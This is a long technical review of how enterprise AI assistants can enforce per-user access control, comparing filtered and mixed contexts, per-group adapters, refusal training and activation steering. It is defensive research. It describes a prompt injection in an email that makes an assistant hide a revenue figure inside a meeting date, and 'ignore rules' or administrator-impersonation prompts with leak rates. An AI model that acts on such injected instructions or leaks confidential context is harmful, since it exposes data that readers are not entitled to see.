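# Long context windows instead of fine-tuning for per-user access control, and whether models keep confidential context confidential

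## The proposal and the terms it rests on

Many organisations now give their staff an AI assistant, a large language model that answers questions and drafts text using the organisation's own documents. Few of those documents are open to everyone. Payroll staff can see salaries, engineers can see designs, and a director may have a plan that nobody else should know about yet. Because all these people use the same assistant, the organisation needs a way to keep one person's data out of another person's answers. It can train separate models on separate bodies of data, or it can keep one model for everybody and supply each user's permitted documents along with the question. The second option has become more attractive as models have become able to take in more text at once.

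Take an invented company, Calder Pumps, with one assistant and three employees. Dana runs the payroll. Viktor designs pumps. Ruth heads the engineering department, which makes her Viktor's manager, and she has also seen a confidential board paper that proposes to close the company's Leeds workshop in May. Their reading rights look like this:

| Document | Dana | Viktor | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | yes | yes | yes |
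| Pump drawings, test reports, workshop calendar | no | yes | yes |
| Salaries of all staff | yes | no | no |
| Appraisals of the engineering team | no | no | yes |
| Board paper on the Leeds workshop | no | no | yes |

Suppose Viktor asks the assistant whether he can have the workshop's test rig in June. The answer it can give depends first on where the company has put its data.

### Weights and context

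A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ), where x₁ to xᵢ₋₁ are the preceding tokens and θ is the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The probabilities depend on nothing else, so unless the model guesses correctly by luck, any fact about Calder Pumps in its answer came from the weights or the preceding text.

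Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, in this case on an organisation's private documents. The training software runs the documents through the model, compares each predicted next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real one more probable. The model can then answer questions about pump drawings without being given the drawings. But training on the drawings and training on the payroll change the same weights, and all of those weights are available for every answer, whether Dana or Viktor is asking. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Bob, who works outside human resources and receives a model fine-tuned on the company's compensation policies. Bob can get those policies out of it, perhaps only in paraphrase, and perhaps without meaning to.

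The other place is the context window, the text a model can read at once when it produces an answer. Its size is measured in tokens, and a window of a million tokens holds about ten copies of the first Harry Potter novel, by Epoch AI's count. The window contains instructions, documents, the conversation so far and the new question. When Viktor asks about the test rig, the harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles this text and the model computes its answer from it. This doesn't change the weights, so if the next question arrives without the workshop calendar, the model no longer has it.

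In retrieval, software selects documents and places them in the context when someone asks a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) gave the technique its usual name and showed that swapping the documents can change a model's answers without retraining. The researchers gave one model two versions of Wikipedia to search, from December 2016 and December 2018, and asked it who held various political offices. It got 70% of the 2016 leaders right with the 2016 version and 68% of the 2018 leaders right with the 2018 version, but at most 12% with the wrong year's version.

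### Lists, roles and least privilege

The proposal borrows from methods of access control that long predate language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined an access control list as a list of the "principals" (roughly, users) who may have access to an object. Each row of the table above is an access control list. Removing a user's name from the list revokes their access, so their next request fails. The program that checks the list compares the requester's name with the names on it, so the wording of the request doesn't affect the result.

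Lists of individual names become unmanageable once there are hundreds of employees and tens of thousands of files. The standard remedy is to use roles. *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* (Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn, 1995) describes a system in which permissions attach to roles and administrators assign people to those roles. If Viktor moves to sales, an administrator changes his role and leaves the files alone. According to NIST, the American standards institute, the formal model dates from 1992 and the current standard from 2012. Most organisations that want an assistant therefore already have such a system.

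Least privilege means that nobody should have more access than a task requires. NIST's *least privilege* entry extends the principle from users to "processes acting on behalf of users", which fairly describes an assistant. When Viktor asks about a pump seal, the assistant should have at most Viktor's access rights, and arguably fewer, since answering does not require every test report he could open. An assistant that can read everything at Calder Pumps breaks the principle by having that access, even if it is instructed to keep information confidential.

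### One model, many contexts

The proposal is to use the same model weights for all users, with no restricted company data in them, and to build each user's context from the data that user is allowed to see. The model receives drawings and test reports along with Viktor's questions, and salary records along with Dana's.

Arora and Ré (2022) proposed an early version of the idea for private individuals in *Can Foundation Models Help Us Achieve Perfect Secrecy?*. It was an alternative to federated learning, in which many people's devices jointly train a model without sharing their raw data, though the trained model can still reveal some of that data. They proposed sending a public model to the user's own device and putting the user's few private examples into the context there, so that information moves onto the device but never off it. They treated this as a form of access control, based on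 the security model that Bell and LaPadula developed in the 1970s, and derived from it a guarantee of "perfect secrecy", meaning that an adversary's chance of learning the private data does not rise as the user works with the system. The guarantee holds even if the model outputs everything in its context, because only the data's owner sees the output. The method was competitive with federated learning on six of seven benchmarks.

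The workplace version appeared the following year in *Revolutionize your Enterprise Data with ChatGPT*, where a Microsoft employee posting as pablocastro (2023) recommended placing company data in the prompt. This needs no retraining, and answers reflect changes in the data at once. ChatGPT could then take only 4,000 tokens, so a search service had to pick out a few passages. According to a reply to a reader beneath the post, on Microsoft's community site, fine-tuning was impractical for this purpose because data changes often and because it would be hard to enforce a constraint such as "not everyone being allowed to see all the documents". The reply added that fine-tuning could still be useful for teaching a style of interaction or a specialised domain.

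The clearest gain is that access is easier to revoke. If Ruth steps down as head of engineering and her assistant was fine-tuned on the board paper, the company must take the model away from her or train another. If the paper is in a document store instead, the harness can stop fetching it for her. *SILO Language Models* (2023) states that systems of this type guarantee that data removed from the store cannot contribute to any later prediction.

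Revocation is not always immediate, however. According to Microsoft's 2026 documentation, Azure AI Search, a service that trims search results to the caller's rights, checks the caller against permission records copied into its own index. A change at the source takes effect only after the next synchronisation, and for files that inherit their permissions from a parent folder or site in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, an administrator has to request an explicit refresh. Also, if the harness keeps Ruth's old chats and feeds them back as context, the board paper may remain in them after the list has changed.

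The design also leaves a record. The sample application pablocastro described let users open all the source text used in a prompt. An auditor at Calder Pumps could use a log of Viktor's contexts as a full list of the restricted company documents that could have influenced his answers, though it would not show which document influenced which sentence. For a fine-tuned model, the corresponding list is the entire training set, which would be little help to the auditor.

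Objections at the time were mostly about capacity. *AdapterSwap* (2024), which instead proposes a small set of extra weights for each access group, points out that retrieval can use only as much text as the window holds, and that it depends on a search component finding the right documents without too much noise. Longer windows have weakened the first objection and, to some extent, the second, since a harness that can send Viktor's whole project archive has less need to guess the five best passages. TechTalks' *Will infinite context windows kill LLM fine-tuning and RAG?* traced the growth of windows from 2,048 tokens in GPT-3 to a million in Gemini 1.5 Pro, and concluded that long windows could replace both techniques for prototypes but not for heavily used systems, where every extra token costs money. Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft also want to keep fine-tuning, which they say embeds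 domain knowledge more effectively than retrieval does. They would let a user have a fine-tuned model only if that user may read every document that went into it. One model per user would satisfy this condition, but they judge that far too expensive.

### Filtered and mixed contexts

We have assumed so far that only the person asking reads the answer. Often other people read it too, and then "the user's permitted data" is the wrong data to put in the context.

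A filtered context contains only data that every reader of the output is allowed to see. A mixed context contains data that at least one reader is not allowed to see, along with an instruction not to reveal it. Let R be the set of people who will read the output and A(d) the set of people on the access control list of document d. The context is filtered if R ⊆ A(d) for every document d in it, and mixed if any document fails this test. Whether a context is filtered therefore depends on who reads the output as well as what the context contains. Ruth's context, which includes the board paper, is filtered while she works alone but becomes mixed once Viktor can see the replies.

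With a filtered context, the system decides what the reader may access before the model runs. The model may still misread a drawing or invent a date, but if the access lists are correct, it cannot disclose anything from its context that the reader had no right to see. With a mixed context, the restricted text is among the tokens from which the model computes its answer, so confidentiality depends on what the model does with it. The designer wants what Saltzer and Schroeder call "confinement", which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. The designer can request confinement with an instruction in the prompt, but the instruction does not ensure it.

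*Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023) examined systems in which a model that other people can query draws on a private document store. It found that adversarial users could recover sensitive entries, and that the private data was at greater risk than with a model that held everything in its weights. Moving data out of the weights does not protect it if the harness then shows it to the model for every user.

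Designers build mixed contexts anyway, because the restricted data are useful. If Dana, Viktor and Ruth plan the summer in a group chat, the only document in the table that all three may read is the staff handbook, and adding participants can shrink that set but never enlarge it. An assistant with Ruth's rights would be far better at planning. Microsoft has taken a middle course in Teams, its workplace chat program. When its Copilot assistant draws on sources that some members of a chat cannot open, the person who asked sees a private preview and decides whether to share it. Microsoft tells users that this review is necessary because the response may contain information that not everyone in the chat has permission to access. The context is still mixed, but a person checks the response before others see it. That person can miss a leak. Bhatt and colleagues describe a prompt injection (instructions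 hidden in an incoming email) that makes the assistant encode a revenue figure as a harmless-looking meeting date, which the reviewer then approves.

Memory creates similar pressure, because assistants increasingly keep notes on a user from earlier conversations and people miss those notes when they are absent. In *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI took the filtered option and left personal memory out of group chats while it explored finer controls. A user replied with a feature request, *Toggle for Personal Memory & Custom Instructions in Group Chats*, complaining that ChatGPT treated the group's creator like a stranger. The user asked for it to load only the creator's memory, which the user thought would prevent privacy issues. This would stop the assistant confusing one person with another, but it would also place the creator's private notes in a context whose output the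 whole group reads. OpenAI began winding down group chats in July 2026 (*Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*). Microsoft again relies on a preview and the asker's approval for answers that may draw on personal memory.

Ruth, the manager, often travels and would like her assistant to answer her team's questions from her own mail and plans, which make its answers better than the handbook's. Suppose Viktor asks whether he can have the test rig in June. Answering yes would mislead him if the closure goes ahead, and answering no would invite him to ask why. Telling him to speak to Ruth may reveal nearly as much, because the assistant answers every other booking question itself. With a filtered context, the assistant would report that the calendar shows the rig free in June. That answer describes the calendar correctly and reveals nothing about the closure, but it is a poor guide to whether the rig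 will be available. Bhatt and colleagues would accept this drawback. Their rule for an assistant that drafts Alice's reply to Bob allows a document into the context only if both of them are permitted to read it, unless Alice expressly consents.

Permissions that apply to whole documents are sometimes too coarse. In IBM's example, a partner, a contractor and an executive all ask about the same product plans. The partner should get a headline, the contractor one relevant deadline, and the executive the full roadmap. If all three answers are in one document, document-level permissions cannot separate them. IBM proposes attaching different extra weights to the model for different users. A designer in a hurry might well give the model the whole roadmap instead, with a note on who may be told what.

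The proposal raises two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a shared model with a filtered context can replace models fine-tuned for each group, doing the work as well and at a tolerable cost. The second, which arises only where the context is mixed, is whether a model reliably keeps confidential material confidential. For example, if Ruth's assistant has read the board paper and has orders to keep it quiet, can she safely let Viktor talk to it? Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, observe that a language model has no built-in notion of who is asking, so a hospital clerk may receive what only a clinician should see. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) contends that secrets in the context window affect the distribution of a model's outputs even when the model refuses to state them.

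## Separate models and adapters for each permission group

Whether a filtered context can replace models fine-tuned for each group depends partly on how many such models an organisation would need. Bhatt and colleagues propose that a user must be able to read every document used to fine-tune a model before they may use it, so the number of models depends on how people's access rights overlap. If Calder Pumps fine-tunes a model on its pump drawings and its engineering appraisals, Ruth may use it because she can read both, but Viktor may not because he can read only the drawings. He would be excluded even if the training data contained ten thousand drawings and only one appraisal.

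### Why one restricted document is enough

The rule is safe because a user who may read every training document could look up anything the model reveals about those documents, in any form. But the rule can be stricter than necessary. A model trained on ten thousand drawings and one appraisal might never reveal anything from the appraisal, in which case there was no need to exclude Viktor. Bhatt and colleagues would exclude him anyway, because models are known to leak training data and no existing defence guarantees that this one won't.

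Part of the leakage is memorisation. Researchers have extracted training text word for word from language models just by querying them, and Bhatt and colleagues cite findings that models memorise more as they and their training sets grow. Leakage through paraphrase is harder to deal with. Fine-tuning is meant to make a model absorb the patterns in a set of documents, and those patterns can be confidential even when no single sentence is. If the appraisals consistently rate site experience above design work, a model trained on them may give Viktor career advice that reflects this, even if it copies no text and he attempts no attack.

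Before training, software can delete repeated passages, which models memorise most readily, and strip out names and identity numbers. This works for a customer database, but removing every name from the board paper on the Leeds workshop would still leave the plan to close a workshop in the text.

Companies also use data-loss-prevention software to scan what leaves their systems for patterns such as card numbers or medical terms. The software could scan a model's answers too, but it can't identify which training document an answer came from or determine whether the reader may see that document. For example, "The workshop is unavailable from May" looks the same whether the model learned it from a shared calendar or from the board paper.

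Differential privacy does come with a theorem. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets T and T′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible resulting models,

Pr[M(T) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(T′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11, so an observer learns almost nothing about that record. But a company's secrets are rarely confined to one record. If fifty documents discuss the Leeds closure, the guarantee for all fifty together weakens to a factor of about 148 (e^(50 × 0.1)). Protecting all fifty as strongly as one record would require ε = 0.002, and Bhatt and colleagues judge that protecting such large groups of records reduces accuracy too much to be practical. The noise also hides the documents from people entitled to use them. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe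 and colleagues (2025) reject the technique for access control because they treat access control as absolute, so even a small, bounded leak counts as a failure.

### Choosing which models to train

A company that accepts the rule still has to decide which documents to train on and who gets the resulting model. Bhatt and colleagues treat this as a graph problem. Users are on one side of the graph and documents on the other, and a line (an "edge") connects each user to every document that user may read. A biclique is a set of users and a set of documents in which every user has an edge to every document. Each biclique corresponds to a model that the rule permits, since the company can train on those documents and give the model to those users.

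Take four documents. D1 is open to users A, B, C, D and E, D2 to A, B and C, D3 to A and D, and D4 to A and B. The five users have five different access sets: A can read everything, B can read D1, D2 and D4, C can read D1 and D2, D can read D1 and D3, and E can read only D1. These are the bicliques that nobody can enlarge without breaking the rule:

| Users who get the model | Documents it learns from | Edges |
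|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | D1 | 5 |
| A, B, C | D1, D2 | 6 |
| A, B | D1, D2, D4 | 6 |
| A, D | D1, D3 | 4 |
| A | D1, D2, D3, D4 | 4 |

Giving each user a model trained on everything they may read takes all five models. A company that can afford only one has to trade users against documents. It can serve everybody with a model trained only on D1, or serve only A with a model trained on everything. The number of edges (users times documents) is a rough measure of the compromise, and both options have six. The graph doesn't show whether D4 matters more to A and B than D2 does to C, but Bhatt and colleagues suggest that a company could give important users or documents extra weight.

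If an administrator names the audience in advance, the software only has to go through the documents once and keep those that the whole audience may read. If the administrator has no preference, the natural target is the biclique with the most edges. Finding it is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

Bhatt and colleagues therefore use a shortcut. They treat each distinct access control list in the company as a candidate audience, collect every document open to that whole audience, and then add any other user who can read all of those documents. They discard candidates with too few users or too few documents and pick the remaining candidate with the most edges. In the example, the four access lists produce the first four rows of the table, so the shortcut finds a best answer. It does not produce the last row because no document is open to A alone.

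The shortcut can also miss the best answer. Suppose one document is open to P, Q and R and another to P, Q and S. Starting from either list, the shortcut finds a model trained on one document and serving three users, which gives three edges. Training on both documents and serving only P and Q would give four. Bhatt and colleagues expect the shortcut to do well in companies, where a few access lists usually govern many documents. Microsoft uses an initial version in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets large customers fine-tune models on their own data.

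The method assumes that the access lists are correct. If someone at Calder Pumps accidentally gives all staff access to a salary file, the software will treat the file as suitable training data for a model that all staff use. The project page for Microsoft's *FineACL*, the research programme behind this work, includes among its topics extraction attacks that exploit misconfigured access lists.

The number of possible access sets grows quickly with the number of labels. If each document carries one of 20 independent labels and a user may hold any combination of them, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible access sets. This upper bound is probably misleading, because a firm of 300 people can have at most 300 access sets in use, and roles usually bring the number well below that. Jayaraman and colleagues make the same point about their own upper bound.

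Shared conversations further increase the number of models needed. When two people read the same answer, the model that produces it must be trained only on documents that both can read, and a firm of 300 people has 44,850 possible pairs. Where no suitable fine-tuned model exists, Bhatt and colleagues propose that the assistant fall back on a general public model, which has not been trained on the company's internal documents.

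### Adapters that the system leaves out

Storing hundreds of full copies of a large model is impractical, so most work on this problem uses adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained for one dataset or group and loaded on top of a shared model. The common form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

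*AdapterSwap* trains one adapter for each access group, or several if the group has a lot of data. When a question arrives, separate software compares it with sample documents from each group and ranks the adapters by relevance, skipping any that the user isn't allowed to use. The researchers tested this with 21 websites, treating each as an access group. They gave a model the first half of a page and measured its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so a lower number means better predictions.

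| Base model | All adapters allowed | Right adapter barred | Two best adapters averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

The jump from the first column of figures to the second shows that the access control works, because without the right adapter the model lacks what it learned from the restricted site. In the last column, averaging the two most relevant adapters removed nearly all the benefit, and three of the four models did worse than they had with the right adapter blocked. When the selection software had to choose a single adapter, it chose the right one only 69% to 81% of the time. *AC-LoRA* (2025) also keeps a separate adapter for each permissioned dataset, and selects among them by the user's permissions and how similar the question is to each adapter's documents.

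Most employees belong to more than one group, so a system needs a way to combine adapters. Jayaraman and colleagues, most of them at Oracle, studied this problem. They divide a company's data into "security domains", each a collection of records that require the same credentials. They define enforcement as correct if every response uses only the shared weights and the adapters for domains that the user may access. They prove that their system meets this definition, provided that users cannot tamper with their own credentials. The proof covers only which weights are used, not the quality of the responses.

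The researchers tried three ways of serving a user with access to several domains. Activate switches on all the permitted adapters at once and averages their effects inside the model. Merge combines those adapters into one beforehand. Union pools the documents and trains a new adapter for each combination of domains that some user holds. To compare the methods, the researchers measured how much accuracy on a domain's questions falls when the system loads adapters for other domains instead of the right ones. A large drop means the right adapters were useful.

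With Llama-3.1-8B and two domains per user, the gap on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, was 0.20 for Activate, 0.18 for Merge and 0.59 for Union. On a collection of newswire articles, it was 0.03, 0.04 and 0.24. Activate collapsed beyond two domains and Merge declined steadily. Union held up beyond four domains but may need up to 2ⁿ adapters for n domains. The researchers ran each fine-tuning setting only once, and they acknowledge that their approach doesn't scale beyond a handful of domains or handle deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps.

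*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary averaging with a merge that takes into account the directions of the adapters' corrections. This merge should help if the interference arises because those directions overlap, which is a common explanation. The paper found practically no difference between the two methods. On SimpleQA, both scored about 0.5% with Llama and 1.2% with Mistral. Scores that low leave little room for one method to beat the other, so the result is weak evidence about the cause of the interference. It also gives no reason to think that merging adapters can replace training on the pooled documents.

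The two groups also interpret a shared metric differently. The "domain distinguishability index" measures how well an auditor can tell, from the model's confidence, which texts came from the active domain's training data. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jayaraman and colleagues got scores close to 1 in most of their tests and took this as a sign that the domains were well separated. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues got about 0.61 to 0.65 and took this as a sign of weak privacy, because it was above chance. The first interpretation fits the set-up better, because someone using the payroll adapter is allowed to read the payroll, so it is no breach if the model recognises payroll documents. A test for leaks would load the engineering adapter and check whether payroll documents are recognisable. They shouldn't be, since the loaded weights weren't trained on them.

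Interference between adapters therefore affects answer quality, not access control. Ruth may get poor answers when the system combines her adapters, but she is allowed to read all the documents they were trained on. The system never uses the weights trained on the appraisals to answer Viktor's questions.

### Models trained to refuse

Other researchers give everyone the same weights and train the model to answer or refuse according to the user's role. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) invented two organisations with 20 roles each. In one, a chief executive supervises 19 people directly, while the other has a layer of department managers in between. Each training example paired a role and a request with the correct output, either an answer or a refusal. The model should deny half of the 1,000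 requests in each test set: 300 from roles in the organisation that lack the necessary rights, 100 from roles outside it, and 100 in which the researchers garbled the role label, for instance by writing "01.02" for "1.2".

In a test using requests adapted from Dolly, a public collection of instructions, six language models wrongly answered 24% to 34% of the requests they should have refused and wrongly refused 17% to 23% of those they should have answered. A separate classifier that only decides whether to grant access did better. The most accurate one was right 90% of the time but still let through 19% of forbidden requests.

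These numbers may make the task look harder than it would be in practice. The researchers assigned the Dolly requests to roles by automatically clustering their wording, so the boundaries had no rationale that a model could work out. But they also generated a dataset with plausible job descriptions, and classifiers based on BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model, let through 28% to 77% of the forbidden requests in it. A correctly filled-in access list makes no errors on the same task.

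Another weakness of the set-up is that the model learns the user's role from a line of text in front of the request. The harness can write that line accurately, but an attacker can type something similar further down. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) instead adds subtle biases to each query depending on who is asking, and trains the model to give sensitive information only when the bias marks an authorised user. This signal should be harder to fake, but the restricted knowledge is still in weights that every user can query, so both designs break the rule proposed by Bhatt and colleagues.

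### Steering the model by permission

Steering changes a model's activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes as it processes a text, without changing its weights. When a context mixes permitted and restricted data, steering is meant to keep the restricted data out of the answer.

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an experiment that gave a model the same question and documents with different permission rules in its instructions. The resulting changes in the model's activations fell into distinct clusters, one for each permission, and most of the variation lay in very few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation.

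PERMIT uses this structure to change the model's activations. It projects an activation h onto a small set of learned directions, z = Rh, and transforms the result using W and b, which are trained for the user's permission level, to get z̃ = Wz + b. It then adds the difference back to the original activation, giving h + αRᵀ(z̃ − z). The factor α sets the strength of the change. The model still leaks if α is too low, and the permitted parts of the answer suffer if it is too high. The best balance in the paper's experiments was at about 0.5.

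PERMIT was tested on questions about hospital records, with four staff roles and four permission levels for each role. With no access rules, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B disclosed restricted details in about 97% of cases. Stating the rules in the prompt cut this to 9.0% for Llama and 42.2% for Qwen, while PERMIT cut it to zero for Llama and 2.5% for Qwen. The quality of the permitted answers was measured by F1 score, which combines completeness and precision. For Llama, it was about the same with PERMIT as with rules in the prompt, at 0.83 in both cases. For Qwen, it was much better with PERMIT, at 0.80 against 0.54.

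Zero leaks on a test set is an impressive result for a model with the restricted record in its context, but attacks did cause some leaks. When the researchers added prompts that told the model to ignore its rules or pretend that the user was an administrator, Llama with PERMIT leaked in 1.0% of cases, compared with 14.0% with rules in the prompt. These were fixed attacks, and someone who can keep trying would presumably do better. Sun and colleagues claim no formal guarantee and describe PERMIT as an addition to existing access control, not a replacement for it.

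*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that needs no training. For each permission class, the system averages the activations from a small sample of queries to get the class's anchor. When a user sends a query, the system measures how far the activations are from the anchor for that user's class. If they are close, the model answers normally. If they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the system pushes the activations towards the user's own anchor and away from the others.

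The test covered five departments and three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Prompts in which the user impersonated someone with more rights succeeded about 90% of the time with no access rules, 28% to 31% with rules in the prompt, and 8% to 10% with anchors. On ordinary questions the violation rate was below 1%, but it was under 5% even with no rules, so this comparison is less informative. The measure counts terms that belong to other departments, so it can miss answers that reveal the same information in other words. Even at a success rate of 8%, an employee who can try impersonation twenty times would probably succeed at least once.

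### Harmless fine-tuning and private context

An organisation might fine-tune a model for reasons unrelated to secrets, such as teaching it a tone of voice, and supply all confidential data through the context. This keeps restricted documents out of the weights. However, *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on innocuous data can make a model much worse at judging when to pass on private information in its context.

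The main experiment used 3,000 invented requests to an office assistant, each with two equally effective replies. In one version, the assistant looked through whatever emails and files it could reach and used what was relevant. In the other, it asked the user before doing so. Neither version contained a privacy violation. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the same models on each version, then tested them on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of 493 scenarios in which an assistant holds private details and must judge whether sharing them is appropriate.

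The models fine-tuned to use information without asking lost 70% of their accuracy on average, and GPT-4o-mini lost 98%. The models fine-tuned to ask first lost less than 1.5%, so the cause was evidently something in the data rather than fine-tuning itself. The first group had a smaller drop, averaging 15%, on CIMemories, a benchmark about details remembered from earlier conversations.

Ordinary public datasets had milder effects in the same direction. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on PrivacyLens fell by 24% after training on emotionally supportive conversations, by 17% after training on customer-service exchanges, and by 20% after training on code with debugging statements that print internal variables. School mathematics problems made almost no difference. The models tuned on supportive conversations and customer service scored about the same as before on tests of general knowledge and of willingness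 to carry out harmful tasks, so a company that ran only those tests would have missed the drop on PrivacyLens.

Goel and colleagues looked in one of the models, Llama-3-8B, for the direction in its activations that separates discreet from indiscreet answers. After fine-tuning, this direction roughly reversed in the final layer, while the equivalent direction for common-sense questions barely moved. They used this finding to score individual training examples and removed the worst-scoring tenth, which reduced GPT-4o-mini's loss from the supportive conversations from 24% to 15%.

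The models in these experiments are old, and current ones may not lose as much discretion. The result also matters less where every context is filtered, and most for an assistant like the one Ruth wants, whose context would contain both her private papers and her team's questions. When Goel and colleagues put up to 256 examples of the same over-eager behaviour into the context instead of training on them, they found no significant loss of discretion. An organisation that wants a house style could therefore try examples in the context before fine-tuning a model.

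### Revoking access to weights

The difficulty of revoking access to a document in a model's weights depends on whether one person or the whole company has lost the right to read it. Suppose that user C in the earlier example loses access to D2. The system must then send C's questions to the model trained only on D1, instead of the one trained on both D1 and D2. This requires no retraining, takes effect as soon as the system makes the switch, and changes nothing for A and B.

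Gaining access is slower. If D gains access to D2, D can immediately use the model for D1 and D2, but no existing model covers exactly D1, D2 and D3.

Deleting a document takes more work. If a court or a customer requires the company to remove D2 altogether, it has to retrain the three of the five models in the table that learned from it. Adapters reduce the retraining when each document was used to train only one of them, because the company can retrain that adapter without the document. *AdapterSwap* reports that this gives a saving of up to 80 times compared with fine-tuning on the whole collection again. In its tests, perplexity on the deleted pages rose from 1.8 to 11.9 for Llama-2 and from 1.4 to 15.4 for Mistral after retraining. The procedure itself guarantees the deletion, because the new adapter was not trained on the deleted page. The Union method of Jayaraman and colleagues largely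 loses this advantage because each domain belongs to half of all possible combinations. With ten domains, a single deletion could require retraining as many as 512 adapters.

The opposite is true of a model trained to refuse, which handles a change of role more easily than a change of rule. If Viktor moves to sales, the harness puts his new role in front of his questions, and the change is instant. But if the company decides that designers may no longer see test reports, it has to retrain the model, because the rule is in the weights. Zhang and colleagues' anchors take less work to replace, since a new permission class needs only a small sample of queries.

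Access lists in a company change every day. Bhatt and colleagues say their rule must continue to hold as people gain and lose rights, but they leave the method to future work. In the meantime, an organisation that keeps a model for each group would have to check every model's training documents against the current lists and withdraw the model from anyone who no longer qualifies.

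## Comparisons of context and fine-tuning for supplying private data

Maintaining a separate model or adapter for every permission group takes so much work that it makes sense only if fine-tuning does something a context window cannot. Calder Pumps might fine-tune its assistant to teach it facts, such as the seal clearance of a particular pump, or tasks and style, such as writing test reports in the house format. It might also want the assistant to learn the skill Viktor has gained in ten years of designing pumps, much of which nobody has written down. Leaving secrecy aside, the evidence that context can replace fine-tuning is good for facts, weaker for tasks and style, and mostly speculative for skill like Viktor's.

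### Facts

*Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. The Amazon researchers tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on questions about five kinds of document: fictional patient records, research papers, stories and essays, company earnings reports, and IBM support notes. Without the documents, the model scored an average of 24.9 out of 100, so it had learned little of the material in training.

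They then supplied each document in several ways. One method put the text in the context. Others put it in the weights by fine-tuning the whole model, training a LoRA adapter, or training "MLP adapters", small extra networks added to each layer. Two more methods, Cartridges and Compaction, store a document in a compact form that the model uses as if it had already read the text. For the training, a larger model wrote questions about each document, and Qwen3-8B answered them with the document in its context. The adapted model then learned to give the same answers without the document.

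| How the model got the document | Average of five | Earnings reports | Patient records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 24.9 | 2.9 | 37.5 |
| Text in context | 73.6 | 66.8 | 87.4 |
| Compaction | 73.4 | 66.4 | 87.7 |
| Cartridge | 70.6 | 62.7 | 81.1 |
| LoRA adapter | 64.5 | 49.0 | 75.3 |
| MLP adapters | 62.2 | 44.1 | 74.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 59.8 | 41.6 | 69.0 |

Fine-tuning did worst on the earnings reports, where the model has to take exact figures from tables and build a formula with them. On the IBM support notes, full fine-tuning and context scored nearly the same (76.0 and 74.7). A pump company's questions are probably more like the earnings-report questions, since Viktor needs exact figures for measurements such as clearances.

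In that test, every method was given the right document. A working assistant has to search for the document and will usually retrieve several candidates. When the researchers supplied up to ten retrieved documents as text, accuracy held steady or rose. With adapters, they had to average the weights for the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell sharply. LoRA's score fell from 57.4 with one document to 23.5 with three on the IBM notes, and from 34.5 to 4.9 on the earnings reports. One adapter trained on all the documents together scored higher, at 40.0 and 13.0, but still poorly. Jayaraman and colleagues had already had the same problem when they combined adapters for several security domains.

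The comparison covered only two mid-sized models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and larger ones may absorb documents better. The researchers used simple averaging for the main results, though the more elaborate merging methods they tried were not significantly better. However, the developers of an earlier method with one adapter per document had reported higher accuracy than with text in context. Rakotonirina and colleagues point out that those tests used Wikipedia paragraphs, which the model had presumably seen in its original training, so the adapters may only have helped it recall them.

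Fine-tuning beat retrieval in one test on facts that were new to the models. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, wrote over 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events of 2024 and tested three models trained on earlier data. Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | No help | Retrieval | Fine-tuned on the articles | Fine-tuned on questions |
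|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 65.4% | 32.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.8% | 67.2% | 32.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 75.3% | 39.2% | 88.4% |

The fine-tuned models' lead in the last column may partly reflect how they were trained, because the training and test questions came from the same passages. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 each wrote two questions about every 200-token passage, and Yang and colleagues trained on DeepSeek-R1's questions and tested on GPT-4's. The fine-tuned models had therefore practised on the same events in the same format, and their output layer could only choose among the options. The retrieval models got three worked examples. They were also old models, and two had never been trained to follow instructions, so they may have been bad at using the passages they received. The researchers did not try retrieval with the models they had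 fine-tuned on questions, a combination that might have done best.

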